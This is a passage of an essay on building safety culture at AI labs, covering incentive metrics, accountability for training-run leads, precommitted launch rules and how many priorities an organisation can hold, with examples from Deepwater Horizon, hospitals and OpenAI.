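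Even when teams count incidents honestly, they can be counting the wrong thing. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, later called that year the best for safety in its history, judging by its overall rate of incidents and their potential severity, and paid its executives bonuses based partly on that record. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. Minor injuries are frequent enough to count, but their number is a poor guide to whether a rig is about to explode. An AI company that rewarded teams for fewer blocked requests or monitoring alerts could make the same mistake.

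OpenAI's September proposals would make leaders of training runs accountable for the safety argument and the response to any incident, and this would affect their performance reviews, according to IT之家. That would give the people with most control over a run a personal reason to ask for safety work early. It could also give them a reason to argue that an embarrassing event was not an incident, so somebody else should decide whether it was.

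Rewarding useful actions seems safer than rewarding months without reported problems. A lab could credit both the person who finds a version mismatch and the colleague who admits to causing it. People could game this too, for instance by reporting dozens of trivial problems, but too many reports are easier to deal with than too few. Any bonus could be small. At a company where some engineers own shares worth millions, a few hundred dollars would mostly work as a public thank-you.

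### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

A company could adopt every arrangement described so far and still launch on the outdated test. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as a component an organisation can add to make itself safer. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. Culture comes from an organisation's history, incentives and who holds power in it. It makes some actions seem legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but somebody still has to take the action and others have to accept it.

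They think acceptance depends largely on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that certain kinds of concern will be decisive, so that nobody has to reargue the matter each time. The invented lab could have agreed in January to delay any launch if the version being launched differs from the one tested, unless someone outside the team approves an exception. The rule would have embarrassed nobody then, but proposing it on Tuesday night, with a friend's mistake in the log and a launch two days away, looks like an attack on the team.

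The warning is persuasive, but it shouldn't discourage companies from trying to plan their culture. Kroll and colleagues drew on accounts of disasters and earlier research. They did not test whether organisations that planned their culture did worse than those that left it alone. The trials in which Zohar and his colleagues gave supervisors feedback suggest that outsiders can deliberately change part of a team's climate within a few months. Perhaps a company can change particular habits fairly quickly but cannot predict how the new habits will combine or whether they will survive the next reorganisation.

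Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that these efforts will fail unless reliability is among a lab's top three priorities. An organisation can pursue only a few priorities at once, so it will neglect the seventh whenever it conflicts with the first six. Changing a culture also takes years of attention from someone with the chief executive's clear support. Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious safety events, but this took about eight years, even though hospital staff can see when they have harmed a patient. Frontier labs may not have that long, since they release new models every few months.

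The number three comes from experience of running organisations rather than from data. An objection from the opposite direction is that only the top priority really counts, and a company that put reliability first might never build anything. A leadership team can probably handle several priorities, but its staff need to know which one takes precedence when they conflict. Staff also need to respect the rules, because if a lab imposes precautions that engineers consider pointless, they may start to ignore the useful ones as well.

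In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had conflicting evidence about the company's priorities. Altman had told them to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the main ChatGPT business, according to The Next Web. In August the company also delayed people's work until its training runs met the new safety requirements. Zohar's research suggests that engineers would have learned more from the August decision, because they could see that it held up their work.
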